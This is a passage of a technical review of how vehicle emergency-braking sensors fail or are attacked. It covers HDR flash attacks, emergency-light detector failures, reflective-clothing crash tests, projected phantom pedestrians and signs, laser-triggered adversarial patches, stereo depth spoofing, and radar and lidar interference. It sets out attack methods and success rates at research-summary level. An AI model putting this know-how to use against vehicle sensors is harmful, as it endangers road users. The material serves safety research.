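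The flash may also saturate the long exposure. Fusion software often ignores saturated pixels, which leaves only the short exposure. At night, the coat might produce just 2 electrons per millisecond. The long exposure would normally record 20 electrons, but the short one records only 2, which is below the 3-electron noise floor in the earlier example, so the coat is lost in the noise. A steady lamp bright enough to saturate the long exposure would also add a lot of light to the short one. The coat might still be hard to see, but the picture would be pale instead of black.

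An attacker doesn't need to know exactly when each exposure starts. Domeke and colleagues cite a commercial chip with exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. The longest lasts more than 60 times as long as the shortest, so a flash is much more likely to fall within it. Ordinary LED flicker can create the same conflict, a problem HDR camera engineers have known about for years.

This conflict should not arise in chips like the Samsung design described earlier, because a flash reaches all the light-sensitive areas of a pixel at the same time. Whether a car is vulnerable therefore depends on its camera chip and can't be determined from the label "HDR" alone.

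### The FLASH experiments

Domeke and colleagues tested this weakness with an attack they named FLASH ("Fusion-Level Attack by Saturating HDR"). It pulses light at regular intervals, so the extra light tends to reach similar parts of the exposure sequence in successive images.

They first tested seven cameras indoors in low light, with the lamp two metres away. Each camera recorded the same scene under four conditions: no added light, steady light, light flashing at randomly varying rates, and FLASH. The researchers matched the steady light to the FLASH lamp's brightness, measured at the camera. These controls are the study's main strength because they help separate the effect of timing from the effect of a bright lamp.

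The table shows the percentage of images that were much darker under FLASH than in the matching control recording. Severe darkening means that average brightness fell by at least 50%, and extreme darkening means that it fell by at least 80%.

| Camera | Severe, compared with steady light | Extreme, compared with steady light | Severe, compared with random flashing | Extreme, compared with random flashing |
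|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 50.0% | 25.1% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.7% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 0% | 19.7% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (HDR not in use) | 27.0% | 1.0% | 30.3% | 6.3% |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The effect differed greatly between cameras. Compared with the steady-light recording, half of the iPhone's images were extremely dark, yet its median image was brighter. The Raspberry Pi AI Camera and the Kodak mostly produced brighter images than under steady light. The onn camera's images kept their overall brightness, but the contrast between the test target and its background fell by 48.8%.

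These percentages compare FLASH with scenes that the control lamps had already brightened, so they overstate how much FLASH darkened the original image. In one comparison with the Wyze security camera, the median brightness value was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under steady light, 81.5 under random flashing and 9.0 under FLASH. The FLASH image was far darker than either control, but only about 20% darker than the image with the lamp off. The camera's behaviour also suggests that the added light darkened the image. It switched on its spotlight or infrared night mode in all ten FLASH trials, but in none of the ten trials with steady light or the ten with random flashing.

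HDR may not explain all of the darkening, because the Raspberry Pi HQ Camera was not using it and 27.0% of its images were still severely darker than under steady light. Pulsed light can also disrupt other parts of a camera, such as exposure control. The most extreme darkening occurred in cameras with HDR or related processing, which fits the proposed mechanism. However, Domeke and colleagues could not observe what caused the darkening inside the commercial cameras, which give no access to the separate exposures or the weights used to combine them.

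HDR can also have opposite effects under steady and flashing light. In the earlier test by Kühr and colleagues, HDR helped a detector find a stop sign despite a laser, with a confidence of 0.99. They used a wide-angle version of the Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3, the model that produced some severely dark images under FLASH. A camera that performs well in steady glare may therefore perform poorly under pulses.

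### The stationary openpilot trial

The researchers also tested a comma 3X, a camera device for cars that runs the driver assistance software openpilot. The car stayed parked outdoors, with the lamp three metres from the camera. They filmed a traffic cone, a speed-limit sign, a pedestrian and the open road, first with the lamp off and then with FLASH.

The result was clearest for the cone. In 23 of the 100 images compared, the area around it was severely darker than with the lamp off, and in the worst image, the cone's contrast with its background fell by 90.8%. But the darkening was intermittent, and in the median image the cone area was more than three times as bright as with the lamp off. The sign, like the pedestrian, only became brighter.

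An object tracker might keep following the cone through scattered dark images but could lose it during a long run of them. Domeke and colleagues report only the overall share, not how long each run lasted, so the 23.0% cannot be converted into a chance of missed braking.

The software's display also changed. When the road was clear, openpilot showed a green path. When an object blocked the road and the lamp was off, the path turned red. Under FLASH, openpilot showed no path. This suggests that the interference affected more than the look of the video, but the researchers did not examine the software's internal detections or plans, so the missing path does not prove that the software missed the object.

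The parked-car trial also lacked the steady and randomly flashing controls from the indoor tests, so it measured the difference between FLASH and no lamp, but not how much of that difference came from the timing of the pulses. Some images contained a dark horizontal band. A rolling shutter can also produce bands, so HDR fusion may not have been the only cause.

### Darkness and distance

FLASH depends strongly on darkness. In a simulation with the lamp four metres away, the strongest lamp darkened the image by 80.2% at night but changed it by only 3.5% in daylight. In tests with the real iPhone, FLASH changed the median brightness by 60.4 units in darkness but by only 6.1 units when the surrounding light reached 27 lux, well below the level of about 400 lux that Köhler and colleagues give for sunset. FLASH therefore suits darker conditions than fine rolling-shutter stripes, which need enough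 light for short exposures.

A car's headlamps also brighten the road ahead, which might weaken FLASH. Domeke and colleagues suggest that cameras with their own lights could benefit in this way, but they did not test this.

Distance is the other main limit. In the simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about ten metres. On the iPhone, the change in brightness fell from 60.6 units at two metres to 12.6 at eight. A car at 54 km/h covers ten metres in two thirds of a second. In the earlier example, the car already needed to brake 30 metres from the van, so if a lamp beside the van worked only within ten metres, the car should have started braking well before the interference became strong. A more powerful lamp would reach further, but nobody has shown FLASH working on a moving car, and the study did not measure braking. The pulses also do not affect radar, so a car with both radar and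 a camera may still detect the obstacle.

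## Why learned detectors fail near bright lights and reflectors

Saturation and badly merged exposures destroy detail before the detector receives the image. In other cases, enough detail survives for a person to easily recognise a car or a pedestrian, but the detector can still miss it. This weakness comes from how detectors learn, and it causes failures even when nobody is attacking the car.

### Detection confidence in unfamiliar images

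An object detector learns from a large collection of images in which people have marked the objects. Training adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the marked objects get high scores and the background gets low ones. The detector learns to recognise a car by whatever edges, colours and shapes usually appear where people have marked one, without being given a definition.

To score part of a new image, the detector measures how strongly these patterns appear, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Many detectors then turn the total, *z*, into a detection confidence between 0 and 1 with the logistic function:

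detection confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A total of 3 gives a confidence of 0.95, 0 gives 0.5, and −0.5 gives 0.38. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector stops reporting a car whose total falls from 3 to −0.5.

Training only shapes a detector's scores for images that resemble the training images. When the detector has to work on a different kind of image, the problem is called distribution shift. Coloured light on a car's bodywork can weaken the patterns that normally raise the score, or add patterns that lower it. The score can also rise where there is no object, because training did not prepare the detector for that case either. A person knows how a flashing lamp changes a scene and can disregard the glow, but the detector includes the glow in its score.

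Emergency vehicles at night are a likely case of distribution shift. Feldman and colleagues found no comprehensive collection of night images showing these vehicles with their lights on. The Berkeley driving dataset, a widely used collection of 100,000 images, lacked such images.

### The PaniCar experiments

The study began with 16 documented crashes in which Teslas hit parked police cars, ambulances or fire engines while Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, was on. People died or suffered serious injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Driver distraction emerged as a primary cause, but neither the agency nor the industry explained why the cars had failed to react.

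Feldman and colleagues mounted red and blue emergency lights on a white Honda Civic and filmed it for 30 seconds with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. The lights were off for the first half and on for the second. The researchers ran four public object detectors on every image. With the lights off, confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it fluctuated, falling below 0.4 in three of the detectors (YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD). In one pair of images, SSD's confidence was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. The researchers named this fluctuation PaniCar.

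Recordings from a second car with driver assistance, five dashcams with driver assistance functions and a smartphone produced similar drops, so the effect was not limited to Tesla's camera. The swings also matched the lamp's flashing. In one recording, confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same frequency a light sensor measured from the lamp. This is much slower than the flashes that cause rolling-shutter stripes or HDR fusion conflicts within a single image. That camera recorded 24 images per second, so one lamp cycle spanned about 18 images. A detector can therefore find the car in some images and lose it in others, even if each image is normally exposed.

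The size of the effect depended on the lamp set. With a blue set, Faster R-CNN still gave the car a score of at least 0.9 in 90% of the images, but with a red and blue set, 20% of its scores fell below 0.4. Colour alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because blue, yellow and red lights all widened the range of scores in a separate test. The two sets also flashed in different patterns.

With emergency lights on, the detectors were less stable in darkness than in daylight. The researchers filmed a grey Ford Fiesta from five metres away with a phone, at intervals of 15 minutes as daylight faded. With the lights on, the lowest confidence from Faster R-CNN was 0.95 in full daylight and 0.59 in darkness. With the lights off, confidence stayed high even in the dark, so darkness alone did not cause the drop. At a threshold of 0.5, Faster R-CNN would still have detected the car throughout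 that test.

Distance had a less obvious effect, with average confidence highest at 10 metres and lower at both 3 and 30 metres. At 3 metres, the lights saturated much of the image. At 30 metres, the car filled only 0.9% of the frame, and the lights could hide it entirely. Faster R-CNN missed the car in its worst images at both of these distances. The result at 30 metres matters more for AEB because a car at town speeds may already need to brake at that range. But if saturation or glare had hidden the car, a person would have struggled with those images too, and the detector was not the only cause of the misses.

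The researchers added three common object trackers to Faster R-CNN, and none made up for the lost detections, not even ByteTrack, which is designed to use boxes with low scores. A tracker works only with the detector's boxes, so the detector's failures carry over to it. A tracker that kept predicting a missing car's position for long would also keep tracking objects that were really gone. The comparison shows confidence over time, so it doesn't establish whether a car's braking software would have discarded the vehicle's position.

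Some braking software would work poorly with detection gaps at this rhythm. The contest system described earlier takes ten images a second and needs six measurements in a row to estimate closing speed. One cycle of the lamp lasts about 0.8 seconds, or about eight images, so if the detector lost the car for two or three images per cycle, the system would rarely have an estimate.

#### How far the results apply to Tesla

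The study used public detectors trained on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs, whereas a carmaker can train on footage from its own fleet. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detectors or to the camera footage from the crashes. They warn that their findings may differ from the true technical causes, and they ask why the cars' radar did not prevent the collisions. The experiments therefore offer a plausible but unproven explanation for the crashes.

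The effect also occurs outside laboratories. When the researchers reported their results to NHTSA, the agency replied that it knew of some driver assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights in the car's path under certain circumstances. It did not name the systems or confirm that unstable confidence caused the failures.

#### A test of the training explanation

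If unfamiliar images cause the problem, training on similar images should reduce it. Feldman and colleagues added artificial emergency lights to about 27,500 night images from the Berkeley dataset, then further trained three detectors on the full set, which also included ordinary daytime scenes. They tested the detectors on real YouTube videos of emergency vehicles. The study also proposes a separate flare-removal filter, but the figures below are for the extra training alone.

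| Detector | Average confidence before | Average confidence after | Scores above 0.5 before | Scores above 0.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.80 | 71% | 91% |
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 51% | 89% |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.40 | 47% | 27% |

More examples of a difficult scene can evidently help some detectors, but not all. Faster R-CNN improved by every measure, which suggests that many of the images still contained enough information to find the car. SSD got worse, and YOLOv3 improved only at a low threshold, with the share of its scores above 0.7 falling from 33% to 1%.

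The detectors had been trained on everyday photographs, so the extra training introduced them to many driving scenes as well as the artificial lights. Without a comparison group trained on the unaltered Berkeley images, the gain cannot be credited to the lights alone. The researchers measured confidence but did not count false detections, so some of the improvement could come from the detectors giving higher scores to everything.

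### Reflective clothing and production cars

The evidence from production cars concerns retroreflective safety clothing, which sends light back towards its source. Drivers and cameras behind the windscreen are both close enough to the headlamps to see it shine. Three motoring organisations have tested whether this helps AEB as much as it helps drivers. Their tests measure braking directly, with the manufacturer's own cameras, detectors and software.

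IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports tests of the 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Each car drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult dummy crossing its path in the dark. The researchers varied the street lighting at the crossing and dressed the dummy in four different outfits: all black, all white, a reflective jacket with black trousers, and all black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, similar to those on road workers' clothing.

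The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda in 88%. The Subaru avoided it in every run but one. The table gives the average speed reduction for the Honda and the Mazda with low beams, where 0% means the car did not slow down.

| Car | Light at the crossing | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
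| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The reflective strips had the clearest effect. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for the outfit with strips, whatever the lighting. At 20 lux, the Mazda cut its speed by 84% for the plain black outfit but did not slow for the same outfit with strips, even though the strips added light to the scene and covered very little of the body.

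The Subaru's only collision also involved the strips, at 10 lux, and the car had slowed by 82% before impact. The Honda had earned the second-highest grade, "advanced", in the institute's earlier night-time rating, which uses a dummy in a black shirt and blue trousers, so a poor system alone cannot explain its failures.

In October 2025, the American Automobile Association (AAA) published a similar test, *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation*. It covered a Honda Accord, a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3, again at 25 mph with an adult dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore ordinary clothes or a high-visibility outfit of the most conspicuous American class. In daylight, the outfit did not worsen the results, and the cars avoided a collision 95% of the time. At night, its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. The Camry avoided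 every collision at night, according to Carscoops, a motoring news site.

The German automobile club ADAC tested six newer cars a year later. Its press release, *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten* (2026), announced that the systems failed with reflective work clothing and children's clothing. The cars were a Mercedes CLA, a Tesla Model Y, a BYD Seal, a Hyundai Tucson, a Dacia Duster and an Opel Astra, as Hesse (2026), in *ADAC-Studie*, reports. The results in the dark were:

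| Dummy | Clothing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary warning vest | All six cars avoided a collision |
| Adult | Standard reflective workwear | Almost all reacted too late or not at all |
| Child | Dark clothing | All six cars detected the child |
| Child | Reflective clothing and school bag | Almost all failed |

Only the Mercedes detected the child in reflective clothing who ran out from behind a parked car. Auto24's *ADAC обнаружила, что современные авто "зависают" от светоотражающей одежды* (2026) adds that the Mercedes responded properly to all the obstacles. ADAC based the runs on the night tests of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, but chose a separate reference speed for each car. The results therefore can't be used to rank the six models, but they show how a given car's response changed with the clothing.

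The three organisations used different cars, dummies and procedures, and each found that some reflective clothing could make AEB worse at night. The effect is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one test track or manufacturer. Reflective clothing is still useful, because human drivers do most of the braking and it helps them see pedestrians far sooner. IIHS estimates that pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, but by close to zero on dark roads.

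### Explanations for the clothing results

Overexposure may contribute to these failures in some cars, but it cannot account for the whole pattern. A reflector lit by headlamps can saturate pixels and spread flare over the body around it, which could explain why the Honda never slowed for the reflective jacket. But if overexposure were the main cause, more reflective material should generally do more harm. Instead, the Mazda slowed by more than half for the jacket and not at all for the narrow strips. On an unlit road, it braked harder for the jacket than for black clothing. All six cars in the ADAC test also stopped for the adult in a reflective vest.

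A second possibility is that the reflectors break up the outline of the body. David Kidd, who led the IIHS study, explains that drivers recognise moving strips on joints and limbs as a walking person, but he thinks the moving strips probably confused the braking systems. A detector that handles one image at a time cannot use movement, and in a single dark image the strips may look like a few separate bright bars. This would explain why the Mazda did worse with strips on the limbs than with a jacket, and why the ADAC cars did worse with workwear than with a vest. It would also fit Auto24's report that low-mounted reflectors in particular disturbed the systems. The Honda's failure with the jacket is harder to explain, although the jacket might have made the upper body stand out while the black trousers vanished into the background.

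A detector may fail on such an outline because its training data included too few examples. People in reflective workwear at night make up a small part of ordinary traffic, so they are probably scarce in driving footage. AAA found that the same clothing caused no trouble by day, when it doesn't shine in the headlamps, so the garments themselves do not seem to be the problem. ADAC suspects the software that classifies road users more than the sensors, and it thinks updates could solve many of the problems. Too few training examples could be the cause, but so could other software faults. To find out, manufacturers would have to retrain the same detector with and without images of reflective clothing.

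Design choices must play some part, because the systems in the Subaru, the Camry and the Mercedes worked in conditions where those in other cars failed. Subaru's system uses two forward cameras and can calculate distance from the difference between their views, so it may rely less on recognising a human shape, though IIHS did not test this. If a car with radar brakes only for objects that the camera has also identified, as the golf cart described earlier does, a camera error can cancel a correct radar detection.

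Manufacturers also have a reason to keep cars from braking for reflectors. Roads are full of marker posts, signs and number plates that shine in the headlamps, and a car that braked for them would be unusable. Software tuned to ignore small bright objects near the ground could also ignore a road worker's legs. This would fit the finding about low reflectors, but nobody has shown that any of the tested cars works this way.

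The evidence suggests that the detector more likely failed to recognise the person than that the camera was blinded, at least for strips on the limbs. It does not show whether the strips broke up the person's outline or the training data lacked similar examples, and these may well be two descriptions of the same failure. IIHS says it is not clear why the Honda and Mazda had trouble with the strips. Recordings of the raw camera images and the detector's scores during the test runs would answer much of the question.

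### Whether accidents and attacks have the same cause

Feldman and colleagues compare the PaniCar weakness to Rowhammer, a fault in computer memory chips that attackers learned to exploit. The comparison holds for emergency lights, because the camera receives the same light whether or not anyone intends harm, and an attacker chooses only when and where the light appears.

An attacker can benefit from that choice even without technical skill, by looking for a combination of lamp, distance and darkness that makes the detector fail instead of waiting for one to occur by accident. The difference between the two lamp sets in the PaniCar study shows how much this could matter. Average results from ordinary traffic would therefore understate the risk from someone who had tried several lamps beforehand.

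Accidental failures near bright lights are less comparable to attacks that depend on precise timing or on calculations about the detector. In the GhostStripe tests, random stripes almost never fooled the sign classifier, while calculated ones usually did. Ordinary LED flicker is very unlikely to produce the right stripes repeatedly.

A simplified detector shows why calculation helps so much. Suppose its total *z* is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, and each weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel by one barely visible step in whichever direction lowers the total:

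change in *z* = −10,000 × 0.001 = −10

If the same small changes have random directions, most of them cancel out, and the typical change is only:

change in *z* ≈ ±√10,000 × 0.001 = ±0.1

For a car with a total of 3, the random change would typically lower the total to no less than about 2.9 and leave the confidence at about 0.95. The calculated change would lower the total to −7 and the confidence to 0.001. A person would see almost no difference between the two images. Attackers can apply the same principle to real detectors, which are more complex than simple sums, by calculating how each pixel affects the score.

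Accidental and calculated failures both occur because the detector relies on patterns that may not mean the same thing to a person. However, a flashing lamp makes a large, obvious change to the image that could occur on any road, while a calculated pattern can be a small change that ordinary traffic would almost never produce. A detector trained on thousands of images of emergency lights may therefore handle the next police car well and still fail against a pattern designed to fool it. Similarly, resistance to tiny pixel changes does not show that a detector can handle glare that covers half a car.

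A lamp gives an attacker little of this fine control. The attacker can vary its position, brightness, colour and flash timing, but Feldman and colleagues argue that nobody can use emergency lighting to add calculated pixel patterns. Careful timing recovers some control, as the stripe attacks show, but an attacker who can print or project an image can control far more detail.

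## Attacks that add, hide or move objects in the sensor's view

Glare and badly merged exposures remove information from the image. An attacker can also supply false information, for example by projecting an image of a pedestrian onto an empty road or by making the car ahead seem closer than it is. The sensor may be working normally, and its data may look just like data from an ordinary scene.

The resulting braking error depends mostly on what has changed in the data:

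| Change in the sensor data | Braking error it tends to cause |
|---|---|
| Loss of all or part of the scene | Missed braking |
| Real obstacle hidden | Missed braking |
| Real obstacle shifted farther away | Missed braking, usually because the car brakes too late |
| Real obstacle shifted closer | False braking |
| False obstacle added | False braking |

A sideways shift can cause either error, because AEB software normally considers only obstacles in or near the car's path.

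A false obstacle must pass every check in the system, but it only has to last until the software triggers the brakes. An attacker can hide a real obstacle by making it fail a single check, though it has to stay hidden until the car is too close to stop.

An attack that makes the camera lose the scene is also easier to detect, as Köhler and colleagues found with their check for sudden image changes. A false pedestrian would probably pass such a check because it changes only a small part of the image.

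### Projected figures and signs

One of the simplest ways to add an object is to project a picture of it. In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) tried this on a Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on camera and display that warns the driver but cannot brake. They drove a Renault Captur fitted with the device through a town. When a drone projected a speed-limit sign, the display showed a limit of 90 km/h on a street where the limit was 30.

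The system accepted a black-and-white version of a coloured sign but rejected all seven wrong shapes, which included a triangle and a star. It ignored limits of 43 and 200 km/h, but read 88 as 80 and both 180 and 190 as 110. A projection lasting a tenth of a second was enough to fool it, and the attack worked best in the evening and at night. Nassi and colleagues tested only the system's sign recognition, although it can also warn of collisions with vehicles and pedestrians.

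The following year, in *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested the Mobileye device again and added a car that could brake, the Tesla Model X. They used versions of the car with two generations of Tesla's driver assistance hardware. In one demonstration, they projected a pedestrian onto a closed road in front of a Model X travelling at 18 mph (29 km/h). The car treated the projection as a person and slowed to 14 mph (23 km/h).

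Other demonstrations hid a stop sign in a video advertisement to simulate a hacked digital billboard. A sign that appeared for 125 milliseconds made Tesla's Autopilot stop the car in the middle of the road. In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) describe a similar run on a university campus in which the sign was visible for half a second, short enough for a driver to miss easily.

The projected pedestrian is the more relevant result for AEB, which brakes for road users and other obstacles but not for signs. The evidence is still limited, because Autopilot was on and the demonstration does not show whether AEB alone would have reacted. The car also slowed by only 4 mph, much less than in an emergency stop, and Tesla has changed its hardware and software since then.

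The Model X had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors, neither of which could detect a flat picture as an obstacle. The researchers did not have access to the car's decision-making software, but they suspect that Tesla followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and let the car react to an object that only the camera had detected. Such a policy would make sense in ordinary traffic, where ignoring a real pedestrian is usually worse than braking for a false one.

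The detector mistakes a projected image of a person for a pedestrian because a good image contains the same visual patterns as a real person. If the training images include no projections labelled as background, the detector does not learn to score them differently from real people. Some detectors also mark people in printed advertisements as pedestrians.

A simple distance calculation can also give a plausible result for a flat picture. The camera-only contest system described earlier would do this for a figure projected onto the road, because the figure's feet are on the road surface. A picture of a person on a roadside billboard is less likely to trigger AEB because it is outside the car's path.

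### Patches that a laser switches on

A printed pattern can also fool a detector, but it normally affects every passing car, so someone is more likely to notice. *L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a printed pattern with a laser so that the attack affects only a chosen car.

The printed part is an adversarial patch, a pattern calculated to change a detector's output. The laser exploits the camera's rolling shutter to add a coloured stripe to the image. The researchers optimised the patch and the stripe together, so that the detector works normally when the laser is off and makes the intended error when the stripe crosses the patch. In the simplified detector from the previous section, the patch moves the total *z* towards the threshold, and the stripe moves it past.

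Liu and colleagues tried to hide real objects and create false ones. In edited image files, hiding succeeded in 95.3% of cases on average and creating in 94.9%. Stop signs were the easiest objects to hide and people were the hardest. The green laser largely destroyed the red colour that helps a detector recognise a stop sign, but this effect would not help hide a pedestrian in ordinary clothes. However, a person was the easiest false object to create. For AEB, these results suggest a greater risk of false braking than of missed braking.

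In outdoor tests, the researchers drove a car with a dashcam towards the patch. They then ran detectors on the video and counted the share of images in which the attack worked:

| Speed | Real object hidden | False object created |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 100% | 85% |
| 20 km/h | 100% | 76% |
| 30 km/h | 92% | 66% |
| 40 km/h | 90% | 57% |
| 50 km/h | 84% | 52% |

The attack succeeded less often at higher speeds because it was harder to keep the laser on the camera. The hiding results appear to depend heavily on the stop sign's vulnerability to green light, so they don't measure how often the attack would hide pedestrians.

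The study's main result is an average success rate of 91.9% with the laser 50 metres from the car. The car was tested at 5 km/h, and the rate counts only the best 50 consecutive images from each run. The patch has to be much closer to the car than the laser does. In a test with a stationary camera, the patch had almost no effect beyond 12 metres because it covered too few pixels.

A car at 50 km/h covers that 12-metre range in less than 0.9 seconds. A false pedestrian that appears at this distance could still cause sudden braking, but a real obstacle that disappears only over the last 12 metres would normally have triggered the brakes already.

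The attacker also needs to know a lot about the target, because the researchers optimised the patches for particular cameras and detectors. In the outdoor tests, patches made to cause false detections in either of two YOLO detectors never caused them in Faster R-CNN. The study did not include a production car. Its only test of driving decisions used a small robot that stops at stop signs, and the attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average.

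### False depth in stereo cameras

An attacker can also change an object's apparent distance while leaving it recognisable. This is possible with stereo cameras, which compare the views from two lenses, as in Subaru's AEB.

An object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images. The difference, called the disparity, is large for a nearby object and small for a distant one:

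distance = focal length × spacing between the cameras ÷ disparity

Here the focal length and disparity are in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, a disparity of 15 pixels means the object is 20 metres away.

To find the disparity, the software takes a small patch of the left image and searches along the same row of the right image for the best match. A wheel or a number plate usually has one clear match. A row of identical stripes has several, each one stripe away from the next. Suppose a van 20 metres ahead has stripes on its back that repeat every 5 pixels in the image:

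| Match the software chooses | Disparity | Calculated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct stripe | 15 pixels | 20 metres |
| Neighbouring stripe on one side | 10 pixels | 30 metres |
| Neighbouring stripe on the other side | 20 pixels | 15 metres |

The errors are unequal because distance is inversely proportional to disparity. Missing the correct stripe by the same number of pixels makes the van appear 10 metres too far away if the disparity is too small, but 5 metres too close if it is too large.

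With perfect images, the three matches would be equally good. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to small differences introduced when pixels sample the scene and when the cameras are calibrated. These differences can make a wrong match look better than the correct one. An attacker can therefore control the apparent distance with a simple repeating pattern.

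The researchers tested two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo images with lidar, and two commercial stereo cameras. With one of the cameras, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it appear closer than it was. Half a second of false depth was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used software framework for self-driving cars. The researchers showed that the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h, but only in a simulator.

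A short error can have this effect because it may change the calculated closing speed as well as the distance. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind a van and both are travelling at the same speed, so the closing speed is zero. If the van suddenly appears 12 metres closer, software that measures the change in distance over the past second will calculate a closing speed of 12 metres per second. The contest system's formula would then give a required deceleration far above the braking threshold. A system that averages over a longer period or rejects sudden jumps would react less strongly.

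The same mechanism could cause missed braking if the pattern makes an obstacle look farther away. But the false distance would have to last through much of the approach, so the half-second result does not show that this would work. The study also tested a self-driving framework, so it does not establish how Subaru's or any other production AEB would respond.

A projected pedestrian depends on a detector mistaking a picture for a person, whereas false stereo depth comes from errors in matching the two images. Both the neural networks and the conventional algorithms, which did not learn from examples, have to decide which parts of the images belong together, and a repeating pattern makes that ambiguous. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that stripes on a fence or other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

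### Radar

Production AEB most often pairs the camera with radar. *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources* (Longman, Mardiks and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which one long-range radar at the front of the car supports both AEB and adaptive cruise control. Light does not affect the radar, but other radio signals can.

Many car radars send out a chirp, a signal whose frequency rises steadily. An echo from an object 30 metres away returns after 0.2 microseconds. If the frequency rises by 10 megahertz per microsecond, the outgoing signal is 2 megahertz higher than the echo when the echo arrives. The radar measures this difference and converts it into a distance.

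A signal from another radar can disturb the measurement in two ways:

- If its frequency rises at the same rate, the difference stays constant, just as it does for a real echo. The radar may then report an obstacle that is not there.
- If its frequency rises at a different rate, the difference keeps changing. The signal's energy spreads over many apparent distances and raises the background noise, which can hide the weak echo of a real obstacle.

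A false echo tends to cause false braking, while jamming, which drowns out the real echoes, tends to cause missed braking. The effect of either attack also depends on how the software uses the camera, which may still detect the obstacle.

Longman and colleagues at General Motors simulated unintentional radar interference on a six-lane motorway with up to 334 vehicles, varying the share that had radar. In light traffic, the probability of detecting a target stayed above 95%. When most vehicles had radar and traffic was heavier, it could fall below 20%. Detection was worse in medium traffic than in the heaviest traffic, because densely packed vehicles block many of each other's signals.

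The researchers checked the simulation by exposing real radars to as many as 30 others, in a shielded chamber and outdoors, and the measurements closely matched it. The lowest detection figures are for future traffic in which each car may have up to seven radars, and current interference remains manageable. The study covers side and short-range radars as well as the forward radar that AEB uses. The results show that radio interference can hide real targets, but not how reliably an attacker could do this to a particular car.

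In a 2016 study, Yan and colleagues sent false signals to the radar and ultrasonic sensors of a Tesla Model S, making it misjudge the distance to nearby obstacles. Nassi and colleagues considered such attacks impractical against a moving car because the equipment had to stay within a specific range of the car. Ultrasonic sensors matter less for AEB because their range is short.

### Lidar

Lidar is common on self-driving test vehicles and available on some production cars, but most AEB systems do not use it. The sensor measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. An echo from a point 30 metres away arrives after about 200 nanoseconds.

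Bright light at the lidar's wavelength can saturate its receiver, much as visible light saturates a camera, and hide the weak echoes from real objects. Spoofing requires more control because the attacker must send laser pulses that the lidar registers as its own echoes, and their arrival time determines the apparent distance. For instance, a false pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the lidar fires produces a point 15 metres away.

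Petit and colleagues showed in 2015 that infrared light could create false lidar readings. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses and give each pulse a recognisable pattern. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) judge in *MirrorGuard* that these measures make precisely timed spoofing impractical, so the older results may not apply to current sensors.

An attacker using mirrors does not need to time any pulses, because the mirrors redirect the lidar's own. Every echo is therefore genuine and carries the right pattern. The lidar calculates each point's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. If a mirror 10 metres away reflects a pulse onto an object 8 metres from the mirror, the lidar places a point 18 metres away, in the direction of the mirror. Enough of these points form a copy of the object in an empty space.

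*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) showed that cheap mirrors can add false obstacles in this way, or hide real ones by deflecting the pulses that would otherwise hit them. In experiments with a real vehicle, the perception and planning software treated the false obstacle as real, which caused unnecessary braking.

Bouferroum and colleagues then studied the consequences in a driving simulator, using the open-source self-driving system Autoware. Without their defence, the vehicle stopped for the false obstacle in every attack run. When another car was following, that car hit the stopped vehicle from behind. This shows how false braking can lead to a collision, although a human driver may react differently from the simulated following car.

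Autoware can stop for a false obstacle without recognising it as a vehicle. It also keeps a map of occupied space, and points marked only as "unknown" can be enough to stop the car. Better training of an object detector would therefore not remove the weakness. The attack is limited in practice because a fixed mirror cannot follow a car, and its effect depends on the path the car takes past it.

### Thermal cameras

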